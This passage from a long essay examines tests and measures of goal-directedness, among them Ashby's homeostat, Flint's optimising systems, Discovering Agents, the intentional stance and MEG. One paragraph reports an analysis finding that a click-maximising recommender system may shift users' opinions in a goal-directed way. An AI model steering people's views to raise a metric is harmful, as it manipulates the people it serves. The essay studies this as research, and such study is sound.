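| Disturbing and restoring forces must be independent of each other | Most real regulators fail, because they work by matching the two |
| The two must be independent except where the system itself links them | A marble in a bowl passes, because shattering the bowl breaks the link |
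| The link between the two must not be simple and direct | A pendulum passes if its length depends on traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

The shattered bowl is the least convincing of these. Nagel's own example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. Once the governor is unhooked, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Shattering the bowl removes the force that brought the marble back, so no second variable is left to vary freely. But if the bowl were bent instead, a different force would act on the marble at the same position. The difference between the engine and the bowl therefore seems to be one of degree, depending on how small a change can break the link while leaving the rest of the system intact.

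A steady push distinguishes the ball from the thermostat better than a brief one does. If a constant wind pushes the ball with a force equal to a tenth of its weight, the ball settles about 2 centimetres from the bottom. If somebody leaves a window slightly open, the furnace runs more often and the room stays in its usual temperature range, unless the room loses heat faster than the furnace can supply it. This test gives useful evidence, but it isn't a definition either, because a ball at the point of a cone-shaped bowl also stays in place until the wind is strong enough to push it up the side.

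Bedau concludes instead that goal-directedness also requires value. Suppose an animal gets its sense of balance from an organ in which a marble-like object sits in a bowl-like hollow. The object moves just as a marble in a bowl does, but its movement benefits the animal, and Bedau thinks this makes it part of a goal-directed system. If he is right, pushing a system cannot establish that it has a goal, because the marble and the object in the organ respond identically to every push.

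### Whether a goal needs a flow of energy

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, uses dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, towards which a system tends to move, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of states that lead to it. Heylighen argues that a goal is an attractor that is far from equilibrium. The system automatically compensates for any disturbance that leaves it in the same basin.

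If a system's next state depends only on its present state, a brief push just gives it a new starting point. Persistence (returning after a push) and plasticity (arriving from different starting points) are then the same ability. They differ when the disturbance lasts and changes how the system moves, as a wall does. The ball in the bowl returns to the bottom after a push, but if a barrier blocks its path, it rests against the barrier, as James's filings do.

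The condition "far from equilibrium" excludes the ball, which can stay at the bottom of a bowl forever without a supply of energy. A system far from equilibrium, such as a living cell, needs a continuing supply of energy to maintain its state. A heated room in winter meets the condition because it cools if the furnace runs out of oil. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from Heylighen's research group in Brussels, lists thermostats keeping rooms at a constant temperature among its examples of goals.

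The restriction excludes the ball, but it seems to include other doubtful cases. Bedau mentions the vortex in a draining bathtub. The vortex lasts only while water keeps flowing into it and often forms again after somebody stirs the water, so it appears to be a far-from-equilibrium attractor, though hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Heylighen could accept the vortex as a very simple goal-directed system, but that would make it harder to exclude the ball for not looking goal-directed.

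### Recovery without energy in Lenia

The restriction may also exclude too much. Cool, Hartl and colleagues make this objection in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), using experiments in Lenia, a simulated world on a grid whose opposite edges join. Each cell holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step, the program takes a weighted average of the cells around each cell and uses a fixed rule to turn that average into a small increase or decrease in the cell's number. Some patterns keep their shape as they glide across the grid, and researchers call them creatures.

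Cool and colleagues took four of these creatures and hid parts of the grid from them. Cells near a hidden region calculated their average only from what remained visible:

`U = K∗(A(1 − B)) / K∗(1 − B)`

A is the state of the grid, K holds the weights, and B is 1 in hidden cells and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ∗ means taking the weighted sum around each cell, and dividing by the denominator compensates for the hidden cells. The researchers put each creature at the centre of ten environments, pointed it in each of 360 directions, and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps.

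Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from the hidden regions, although no rule specifies this, and the fourth, S1s, usually died. The most robust, O2u, began to turn before its body reached a hidden region, because its outer cells use information from some distance away. Another often followed the region's edge, and a third sometimes collapsed into a different shape and then headed the opposite way.

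In a second experiment, the researchers placed a lasting hidden patch, three cells wide and three cells high, at each active point on a creature's body. To decide whether a creature had recovered, they compared its cell values with those in 5,400 snapshots of undisturbed creatures of the same kind. Creatures generally turned away from the side with the patch. They made large turns only when they took a long time to recover and became badly distorted while recovering. The patches that caused large turns were next to places where a patch killed the creature or permanently changed it.

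The creatures recover their shape but not their direction, which Cool and colleagues call *partial equifinality*. Whether they pass the test therefore depends on which goal the experimenter proposes. A creature that turns away from a hidden region fails if the proposed goal is "keep heading north" but passes if it is "keep this shape", since the turn is part of how the creature survives.

Lenia has no variable that represents energy, so Heylighen's restriction would rule these creatures out however well they recover. Cool and colleagues suggest instead grading systems by the structure of their attractors and basins, on a scale that would also include the ball in the bowl. Heylighen could reply that the creatures only look goal-directed. The experiments can't refute that, because the dispute is over whether recovery is enough for a goal. But he would then have to explain what a flow of energy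 adds, other than excluding the ball. Cool and colleagues leave open whether the shape of a basin is enough to measure goal-directedness.

### Flint's optimising systems

Another option is to accept the ball as a minimal case of goal-directedness. Norbert Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth similarly conceded in 1950 that it seemed desirable to call the motion of a compass needle purposeful, with its resting position as the goal. Nagel thought that a concept this broad would be useless, because it would apply to almost every process.

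*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) counts the ball as an *optimising system* but grades the systems that qualify. Flint defines this as a system that tends to move from a broad basin of attraction towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The system includes both the thing that does the work and the thing it works on, so in the heated house it is the thermostat, furnace and room together. Flint therefore doesn't need to decide first where the agent ends, a problem that made it hard to say what starts an activity.

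One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller:

`new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)`

The estimate starts at 1, rises to 1.004 and continues towards 1.414. If somebody overwrites it with 1.8 halfway through, the next step lowers it to about 1.791, and it still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference.

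The program reaches 1.414 from only some starting numbers, although Flint writes as if any would do. From −1 it goes to −1.414, at 0 it stops immediately because the slope is zero, and from 100 each correction overshoots by more than the one before. Testing only a few disturbances can therefore mislead an experimenter. Trying only values between 1 and 2 would show perfect recovery, while trying only 100 might suggest that the program had no target.

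Requiring the target to be smaller than the basin excludes some things that merely stay as they are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but if somebody takes a drop out, the cap doesn't put it back. Disturbing a system also helps when it is idle. A sealed, well-insulated room and a room with a thermostat may both stay at 20 degrees for a week, and somebody has to change the temperature to find out which one would return to 20.

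Flint grades optimising systems partly by *robustness*, meaning the variety and size of the disturbances a system can overcome. A ball in a valley is more robust with a capable robot looking after it, because it can then get past a barrier that would otherwise stop it. But the robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since changing a single bit of the robot's code might disable it. It is therefore not obvious how to rank all systems in a single order, and giving recovery a numerical score requires further assumptions. Still, grading systems answers much of Nagel's complaint, because a concept that applies to almost everything can be useful if it applies to different things in very different degrees.

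*Retargetability* is perhaps Flint's most useful addition. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target and leave it just as good at reaching targets. A small change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top of the valley, but no change that small would make the ball roll there by itself. A thermostat is also easy to retarget, although turning its dial is not quite a microscopic change. Retargetability captures much of what Nagel wanted from independence, since the link between disturbance and response can change while the parts stay the same. It counts against trees, because changing the shape of their leaves would mean altering the genes in every cell, but Flint still accepts them as optimising systems.

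### Missing goals, rival goals and repeated failure

A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. Okasha uses this case against accounts that rely on feedback alone, because a stream that no longer exists can't send a signal. The usual reply is that the salmon would have reached the stream if it had still been there. People can use the same kind of reasoning to say that a thermostat in a warm room has a goal, and it is just as reasonable for the salmon if there is evidence of what salmon do when the stream exists.

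Rival goals are harder to deal with. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat would chase a mouse if one came out, but it would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. Tugby explains that if we infer the cat's goals from what it would do, we must conclude that getting cream is one of them, even if the cat is waiting only for a mouse.

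An experimenter can sometimes tell which of two possible goals a system has by disturbing one without the other. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that the plankton are keeping their light level steady, even if the benefit comes from something that normally varies with the light, such as safety from predators. The same method works on a thermostat. If somebody holds a candle next to the sensor, the furnace stays off while the rest of the room gets cold. This shows that the thermostat maintains the temperature at its sensor, which usually matches the temperature of the room. But if two outcomes change together under every disturbance, the test can't show which one is the goal.

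Some systems regularly miss their goals, such as a machine that always overshoots its target. Babcock and McShea (2022) reply that the possibility of failure is part of what "try" means, since a lion that always caught the gazelle would have no need to try. That explains why a system can fail once and still have a goal, but not how to identify the goal of a system that never succeeds. Tugby mentions a bird of prey that tries to kill its victims but keeps wounding them instead, which would fit the goal of wounding them equally well.

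To allow for failure, one could say that a goal-directed system would reach its goal if nothing got in the way. Tugby points out that nobody can list every possible obstacle, and that defining an obstacle as whatever prevents success makes the statement empty. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real power of the system that explains how it behaves when disturbed, rather than as that behaviour itself. Okasha would look for an inner representation of the goal. On either view, a system can have a goal that it never reaches, but an experimenter would still have to find the power or the representation.

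These objections weaken the definition more than the test. An experimenter doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to report that a thermostat restored 20 degrees after forty different disturbances and failed when the outdoor temperature fell below −15. That would be good evidence of what the system maintains, and over what range, even if it doesn't settle what a goal is.

Some systems have no intermediate estimate for an experimenter to disturb. In a comment on Flint's essay, John Wentworth pointed out that a program can find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation directly. To minimise (x − 3)², for example, it can set the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and get 3 without first making a worse estimate. Flint replied, correctly, that most practical methods work by repeated improvement. But if a program solves the equation directly, its failure to recover from an overwritten answer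 is very weak evidence about whether it was optimising.

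## Changing what the system's actions do, to see whether it adapts

Opening a window changes a room's temperature, but the heater still warms the room whenever it runs. An experimenter could instead change what the thermostat's actions do, for example by replacing the heater with a cooler. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

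Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent acts as it does because of what the action leads to. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would get past it. They therefore don't count the rock as an agent, even though it blocks the original pipe perfectly.

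### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. There is cheese in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

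`0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70`

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so it should choose right. An experimenter can change the ice, the usual place of the cheese, or both.

| Chance of reaching the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
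| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

A mouse whose choices come to match the last column is adapting to the consequences of its actions. The bottom row is a useful check because the two changes cancel out there, so a mouse that switched sides whenever anything changed would get that row wrong.

The mouse can adapt only to changes it can discover. Suppose the experimenter picks up the mouse during one trial and puts it in the left square. This changes the mouse's position, but the ice is the same as before, so the mouse has no reason to choose differently next time. If the experimenter makes the ice more slippery in every trial, the mouse can learn about it and adjust. Kenton and colleagues call moving the mouse an *object-level intervention* and changing the ice a *mechanism intervention*, because changing the ice alters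 the rule that turns choices into positions. Their test relies on mechanism interventions, whereas opening a window or carrying in a tub of ice is closer to an object-level intervention.

Mechanism interventions can also help to identify the goal. Suppose the experimenter starts handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse was only going to the right square for the cheese, it should stop adjusting to changes in the ice. If it still adjusts to reach that square, the square itself seems to be its goal. This test helps to separate goals that usually go together, which are hard to tell apart by pushing a system and watching it return.

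Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a proposed recommender system that chooses content to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system has no incentive to change people's opinions. But if developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to content will change the model, and training will produce different recommendations. By this test, the system may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

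### A heater that cools

Suppose it is winter and the thermostat's heater now cools the room. When the room falls to 18 degrees, the thermostat switches the device on and the room gets colder. The thermostat's rule is to leave the device on until the room reaches 20 degrees, so the device keeps running. The sensor registers the falling temperature, but nothing in the thermostat uses that information to change the rule.

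Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same two conclusions about reinforcement learning. After training, developers can freeze the policy so that it no longer changes. If they train a software mouse in the original world, it learns to go right and gets the cheese 70% of the time. If they then freeze the policy and put the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse still goes right and gets the cheese only 30% of the time. If they train it again, it learns to go left and gets the cheese 70% of the time. Only the training process adapts, so Kenton and colleagues call it an agent but say that the learned policy generally isn't one.

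A frozen policy can still adapt if it includes instructions for changing course. For example, a mouse with a memory could have a fixed rule to try the other side after five failures in a row. It would still find the cheese, even though its program didn't change after training.

Including the creation process makes the test much easier to pass. A doorbell passes because its makers would have built it differently if pressing the button had cut the current instead of completing the circuit. Even the rock passes if a plumber picked it to fit the pipe. In these cases the designer or plumber adapts, so we learn little about the object from the result.

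Ryan Carey raised a related problem in a comment on a 2022 forum post by zac_kenton, also titled *Discovering Agents*. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that people would have different reflexes if they had evolved under different conditions. He therefore traced a reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution", much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He added that he wanted a notion of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves rather than by inheritance.

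Whether to include the designers depends on what one wants to predict. Including them helps predict how next year's thermostat will differ from this year's, but not what the thermostat on the wall will do when its heater is miswired, because they won't be there to fix it. Kenton and colleagues say that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires including the creation process, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. That seems right as an explanation of how the thermostat came to suit its job so well, but it is no reason to expect the thermostat to cope with a new situation.

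### Two feedback loops in the homeostat

W. Ross Ashby had built a machine that could cope with a miswired connection by itself. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, describes the homeostat as four connected units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The further a magnet swings from its central position, the stronger the current its unit sends to the other three. A unit can also feed current back to itself. The currents pass through coils that push the magnets, so every magnet affects all the others. For the first unit, this gives

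`dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄`

Here x₁ to x₄ are the distances of the magnets from their central positions, and a₁₂ is the strength and direction of unit 2's push on unit 1. The other three units have equations of the same form. With some values of the a's, the magnets return to the centre after a push, as the temperature of a heated room returns to 20 degrees. With other values, the magnets swing away from the centre faster and faster.

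This is the fast feedback loop, and a thermostat has one too. The homeostat also has a slow loop that changes the a's. If a magnet swings more than about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a stepping switch in that unit moves to its next position, which gives some of the a's new values. The switch moves again about every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back within that range, and the machine then keeps the values it has reached.

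Each of the four switches has 25 positions, so there are 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers, so the machine in effect searches at random, even though each switch goes through its positions in a fixed order. He called this kind of system *ultrastable*, meaning that it rejects arrangements that carry its main variables to their limits and keeps the first one that doesn't.

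### Ashby's reversed connections

Ashby's simplest trial used a single unit connected to itself, so that the magnet's displacement x followed dx/dt = ax. If a is −0.5, a displaced magnet returns to the centre. Reversing the connection changes a to +0.5, and the magnet moves further and further from the centre. When Ashby did this, the magnet passed its limit, the switch moved once, and the new value happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three new values failed before a fourth worked.

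A trial with two units is closer to the case of the reversed heater. Ashby set unit 1's effect on unit 2 by hand and let the stepping switch set unit 2's effect on unit 1. At first the pair was stable, and when unit 2 moved up, unit 1 moved up too. Ashby then reversed unit 1's effect on unit 2. Both magnets ran past their limits, the switch in unit 1 moved one step, and the pair became stable again. Unit 1 now moved down when unit 2 moved up, so the machine had compensated for Ashby's reversal with a second one.

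Ashby suggested thinking of unit 1 as an animal and the reversal as an experimenter's change to its surroundings. A rat that has learned to find food down the right fork of a maze has to reverse its behaviour if the food is down the left fork in the next maze. On this reading, unit 1 changed the way it responded when its output came to have the opposite effect on its world, as Kenton and colleagues require of an agent.

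Ashby made a very similar comparison seventy years earlier. An ordinary automatic pilot connected to an aeroplane's ailerons the wrong way round makes a small roll worse, and never stops doing so. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll was large enough to start the stepping switches, it would try new connections until one of them levelled the plane.

The homeostat adapts when the effects of its actions change, even though it acts only when disturbed. Its magnets rest until something moves them, and its switches rest until a magnet goes out of bounds, which is why Walter compared it to a sleeping cat. Ashby's definition of trial and error requires the organism to make trials only when it is "dissatisfied" or "irritated". So a machine that acts only when disturbed can pass a test that the thermostat fails. The thermostat fails because it can't change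 its rule when the rule stops working, not because it waits for cold air.

A system can adapt to a change in what its actions do only if one of its available policies works after the change. Suppose a thermostat had a slow loop added to it, so that whenever the room stayed below 15 or above 25 degrees for an hour, a switch chose at random between the rules "on when cold" and "on when warm". If the heater were then changed so that it cooled the room, the second rule would make the thermostat work as an air conditioner in July. In January neither rule could warm the room, so the switch would keep choosing between them.

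The homeostat could also adapt to changes that Ashby hadn't thought of when he built it. In one trial he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and it found new values that worked. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new values had relied on the fibre. Battle's wheeled homeostat found similarly specific solutions. When he analysed the connections that had it circling a lamp on its right, he found no stable solution with the lamp on its left.

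### Does the homeostat change its policy?

One could object that the homeostat never changes its policy, because a description of the whole machine, including the positions of its switches, would contain the fixed rule "if a magnet goes out of bounds, move the switch". Ashby accepts this, and says that in one sense an ultrastable system is no different from an ordinary stable one. We see a difference only if we compare how the magnets behave and leave the switches out of the description.

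This is Carey's question about what counts as a policy, applied to a machine with only a few parts. The homeostat changes its policy if the policy is the way its magnets currently affect one another, but not if it is the complete rule the machine follows. Under the second definition, the software mouse that switches sides after five failures also keeps one policy throughout. Everitt answered that repeated trials give a natural way to draw the line. The policy is what the system does from trial to trial once it has settled, and a mechanism intervention is a change that lasts long enough for the system to settle again. By that standard the homeostat changes its policy, because it settles into a different response after the reversal.

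Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, and that the important question is what. Asking this seems a better way to compare the two machines than asking which is really adaptive. The thermostat adapts to cold air, while the homeostat adapts to pushes on its magnets and to reversed connections.

The choice of boundary also matters. In the trial with two units, unit 1 is the animal and unit 2 its surroundings only because Ashby describes them that way. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) quotes a later edition of his book, in which he calls the line between organism and environment "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary". Similarly, the results of Kenton and colleagues' method depend on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out a decision but includes its immediate effects, the method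 will label those effects as decisions.

The homeostat passes the informal test, but Kenton and colleagues' formal guarantee doesn't cover it. They prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under several assumptions, including that agents choose the best available policy and that an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one. The homeostat stops at the first values that keep its magnets in bounds, and which values those are depends on where its switches happened to be.

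Another of Ashby's trials shows how the test could miss an adaptive system. He reversed a connection from time to time, and the switches moved until they reached values that kept the machine stable with the connection either way round. After that, reversing the connection no longer moved the switches. An experimenter who started testing then would see no change of policy and might conclude that the machine couldn't adapt, when it had already found a policy that worked both ways. For a fair test, the experimenter would have to make a change that the current policy can't handle.

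### The cost of searching at random

If each new arrangement has a probability p of being stable, the machine will need 1/p attempts on average. For a single unit whose value is as likely to be positive as negative, p is 1/2, so it needs two attempts on average. For two units with all four values random, p is 1/4, so it needs four. Ashby tested larger sets of random numbers by hand, and the results suggested but did not prove that large systems assembled at random are rarely stable. He thought a homeostat the size of a brain would have practically no chance of finding a stable arrangement.

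Needing one arrangement to work in many situations is just as costly. Ashby supposes that each arrangement has a one in ten chance of working in any given environment, and that the machine can try ten a second. The average time to find one that works in N environments is then

`t = 10ᴺ / 10 seconds`

This time is 100 seconds for three environments and about 3.2 billion centuries for twenty. Ashby's remedy was to stop having every part affect every other, so that a system can adapt in one part without upsetting the rest. For example, an experienced driver can change gear without affecting the steering, whereas a learner may swerve towards the pavement.

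The homeostat also has no memory, so if it adapts to one environment and then to another, it has to start from scratch when the first one returns. Rats can learn from earlier trials. When the psychologist O. H. Mowrer put a rat in a box with an electrified floor, it jumped, squealed and bit at the grill until it happened to press a pedal that stopped the shocks. After the tenth trial it usually went straight to the pedal. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes a later version of the homeostat in which a memory of successful trials biases the search and speeds it up. Machine-learning researchers have also borrowed the idea of two loops. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes a fast loop that recalls stored patterns and a slow one that changes the structure of the memory when recall fails.

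This adaptation depends on the limits being in the right place, and Ashby chose them. If they don't correspond to what the system needs, he writes, it may seek the wrong goal or do nothing until it is in serious danger. He mentions a seven-year-old girl who had never been able to feel pain. Her mother had several times smelled burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. The girl could presumably have learned to avoid stoves, but she felt no pain to prompt her to. In the same way, a homeostat with its limits set too wide would not try anything new until its magnets had swung a long way. Passing the adaptation test therefore shows that a system can change its policy to protect some variable, but not why it protects that one.

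### Grading systems by how they adapt

A yes-or-no test groups the homeostat with rats and people but excludes the thermostat. That grouping is strange, and several researchers prefer to speak of degrees of agency. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. In their example, a person puts on a coat when it gets cold, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, also treats agency as a matter of degree, and is content to say that a thermostat "pursues a temperature".

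Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn the definition from *Discovering Agents* into three conditions for what they call *functional agency*. The system must generate actions towards some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They grade each ability separately:

| System | How it chooses actions | What it represents about outcomes | How it adapts |
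|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | reacts to the current temperature | nothing | not at all |
| Autonomous car | estimates its own state and that of its surroundings | how steering and braking affect its movement | adjusts its driving to conditions |
| Robotic gripper | estimates where the object is | how its grip moves the object | updates its policy after success or failure |
| Language model | uses the conversation so far | correlations between prompts and responses | uses the context, with its parameters unchanged |
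| Human | uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | what would have happened otherwise | reflects on its own learning and changes it |

The thermostat has no functional agency because it can't adapt. Miehling and colleagues let the objective come from somebody else and require only that the system find its own means. They also count a language model's use of context as adaptation even though its parameters stay fixed, so a frozen system can have some functional agency. This standard is easier for a frozen policy to meet than the one in *Discovering Agents*, mostly because Miehling and colleagues count changes in behaviour within a single conversation.

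Miehling and colleagues don't grade the homeostat, but in their first two columns it would rate no higher than a thermostat, because it reacts only to the present positions of its magnets and doesn't seem to represent outcomes at all. In the last column it would rate near the robotic gripper, because it changes the connection between what it senses and what it does. Functional agency requires all three abilities, so the homeostat would not have it, even though it adapts to a reversed connection.

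Whether that verdict is right depends on whether pursuing a goal requires some model of what actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that goal-directed agents must acquire such models to reach a certain degree of flexibility. The homeostat isn't a counterexample, because it isn't very flexible. It has one goal, and after each change it has to fail before it starts to search. Ashby described a situation in which this would be useless. Suppose one position of the magnets released a powerful spring that dragged them all away from the centre. The homeostat would not avoid that position, because every magnet would be within its limits until the spring was released.

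## Scoring how well a goal predicts the behaviour

The homeostat doesn't seem to represent what its actions lead to, but an observer can still predict its behaviour by assuming that it has a goal. Whichever connection Ashby reverses, the magnets will probably end up back within their limits, and the observer can predict this without knowing how any of the switches are set. Some philosophers and machine-learning researchers hold that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming one helps to predict what it will do.

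### Dennett's intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, an observer works out what the electric currents in the machine will do. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that the program runs as written and works out the move from its instructions. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the computer as a rational player that knows where the pieces are and wants to win, and predicts that it will make the best move. Tracing the currents would take far too long, and Dennett thought the best programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to follow. An opponent who assumes that the computer wants to win can still predict its moves fairly well.

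People predict animals in the same way. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, almost anyone can say which way it will go without knowing about its brain or training.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that having beliefs and desires just is being predictable in this way, reliably and across many situations. His examples include clams and thermostats. He writes that a thermostat turns off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. By this standard, a system that acts only when disturbed can still have a goal, since the intentional stance correctly predicts that the boiler will stay off in a warm room.

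If prediction is the test, though, whether a system has goals may seem to depend on how little the observer knows about it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises this worry in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods, and stopped when they understood the weather. Perhaps people likewise say a machine "wants to win" only until they learn how it works.

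In *The intentional stance*, Dennett replies by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. If they never thought of people as having beliefs and desires, he argues, they would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour that only the intentional stance can describe.

The reply is more convincing for people than for thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers all these cases and nothing else. Saying that it wants food does cover them. A thermostat does badly on this condition, because one mechanism explains every case in which it closes its switch.

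### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. A "device" description lists what the system does in response to each input, while an "agent" description gives a goal and works out from it what the system should do. Each description assigns a probability to what the system actually did. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives

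`P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)`

where A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the agent descriptions, and D is the same average for the device descriptions. If A is 0.03 and D is 0.01, the system is an agent with probability 0.75.

They put the thermostat "on the knife edge". "If it is colder than the set temperature, start heating" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of its behaviour, so neither has much of an advantage.

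AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go-playing program that chooses a move from the current position without searching ahead, is a clearer case. It only reacts, but a mechanical description of it would be a very long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its play quite well. So a purely reactive system can be a strong candidate for having a goal. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale from Chiappetta and Mahari that gives the lowest score for purpose to a system with "no goal representation; behavior purely reactive", as if the two always went together.

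Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device descriptions are tables that give a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four moves, so about 10¹⁴ tables are possible. Each move in each situation starts with a probability of 1/4. After the triangle turns left once in a situation, the probability that it turns left there again rises to 2/5, and after two left turns to 1/2. In the agent descriptions, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a mistake.

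The table's middle columns show how badly each kind of description predicted the path, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the description assigned to that path. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | almost 1 |
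| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The triangle that changes balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal in that case. If the goal must stay the same, the agent figure rises to 92.1 and the device description scores better.

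The most relevant example for reactive systems is the triangle that turns at walls. Orseau and colleagues say that a simple rule with no goal in it explains the triangle's path, though one may be tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid walls. They may be right, but their experiment didn't compare the rule with the goal of avoiding walls, because the only goals on the list were the four balloons. A low probability of being an agent may therefore mean only that nobody listed the right goal.

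The result also depends on how much weight the observer gives each description beforehand. Orseau and colleagues consider counting every possible program as a device, with shorter programs getting more weight. But some of those programs plan towards goals, so a device can imitate any agent with a program that is longer by a fixed amount. Giving slow programs less weight creates the opposite problem. The agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time their planning takes, so almost everything may look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest an additional penalty on agents to compensate. These choices could easily decide whether the thermostat counts as an agent, though they hardly matter for a triangle running in circles.

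### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how goal-directed a system is, not whether it is an agent. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, U, which gives a number to each outcome according to how good it is. The next step is to model what a system pursuing U would do. Since a system can pursue a goal badly, MacDermott and colleagues include a model for every level of success. At each level they choose the policy that is otherwise as random as possible, which is the "maximum entropy" part, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its skill. For a single decision, the probability that the model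 takes action d in situation s is

`p(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))`

where U(d, s) is the utility that the action is expected to bring and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β sets the skill. At zero the model picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The score is then

`MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ]`

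Here D is the action the system takes, n is the number of actions available, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system runs. MEG is the average log probability that the best-predicting model gives to the system's actions, minus the average log probability that a random guess would give them.

Their example is a mouse that can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, with each equally likely. Suppose that it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also does so 80% of the time, and its average is

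`0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50`

A random guess gets log(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average is 0 and its score is 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score:

- *It doesn't depend on the units of utility.* Doubling every utility, or adding 10 to each, leaves MEG the same. If β always had to be 1, doubling the value of the cheese would make a perfect mouse look more goal-directed.
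- *It has fixed bounds.* It is 0 for a system that acts at random and can't exceed the sum of log n over all decisions. A system reaches this maximum if it always takes the best action and there is only one best action each time.
- *It is 0 for any goal that the system can't affect.*

The upper bound grows with the size of the task (it is 6.9 for ten decisions between two actions), so a higher score on a longer task doesn't necessarily mean the system is more goal-directed.

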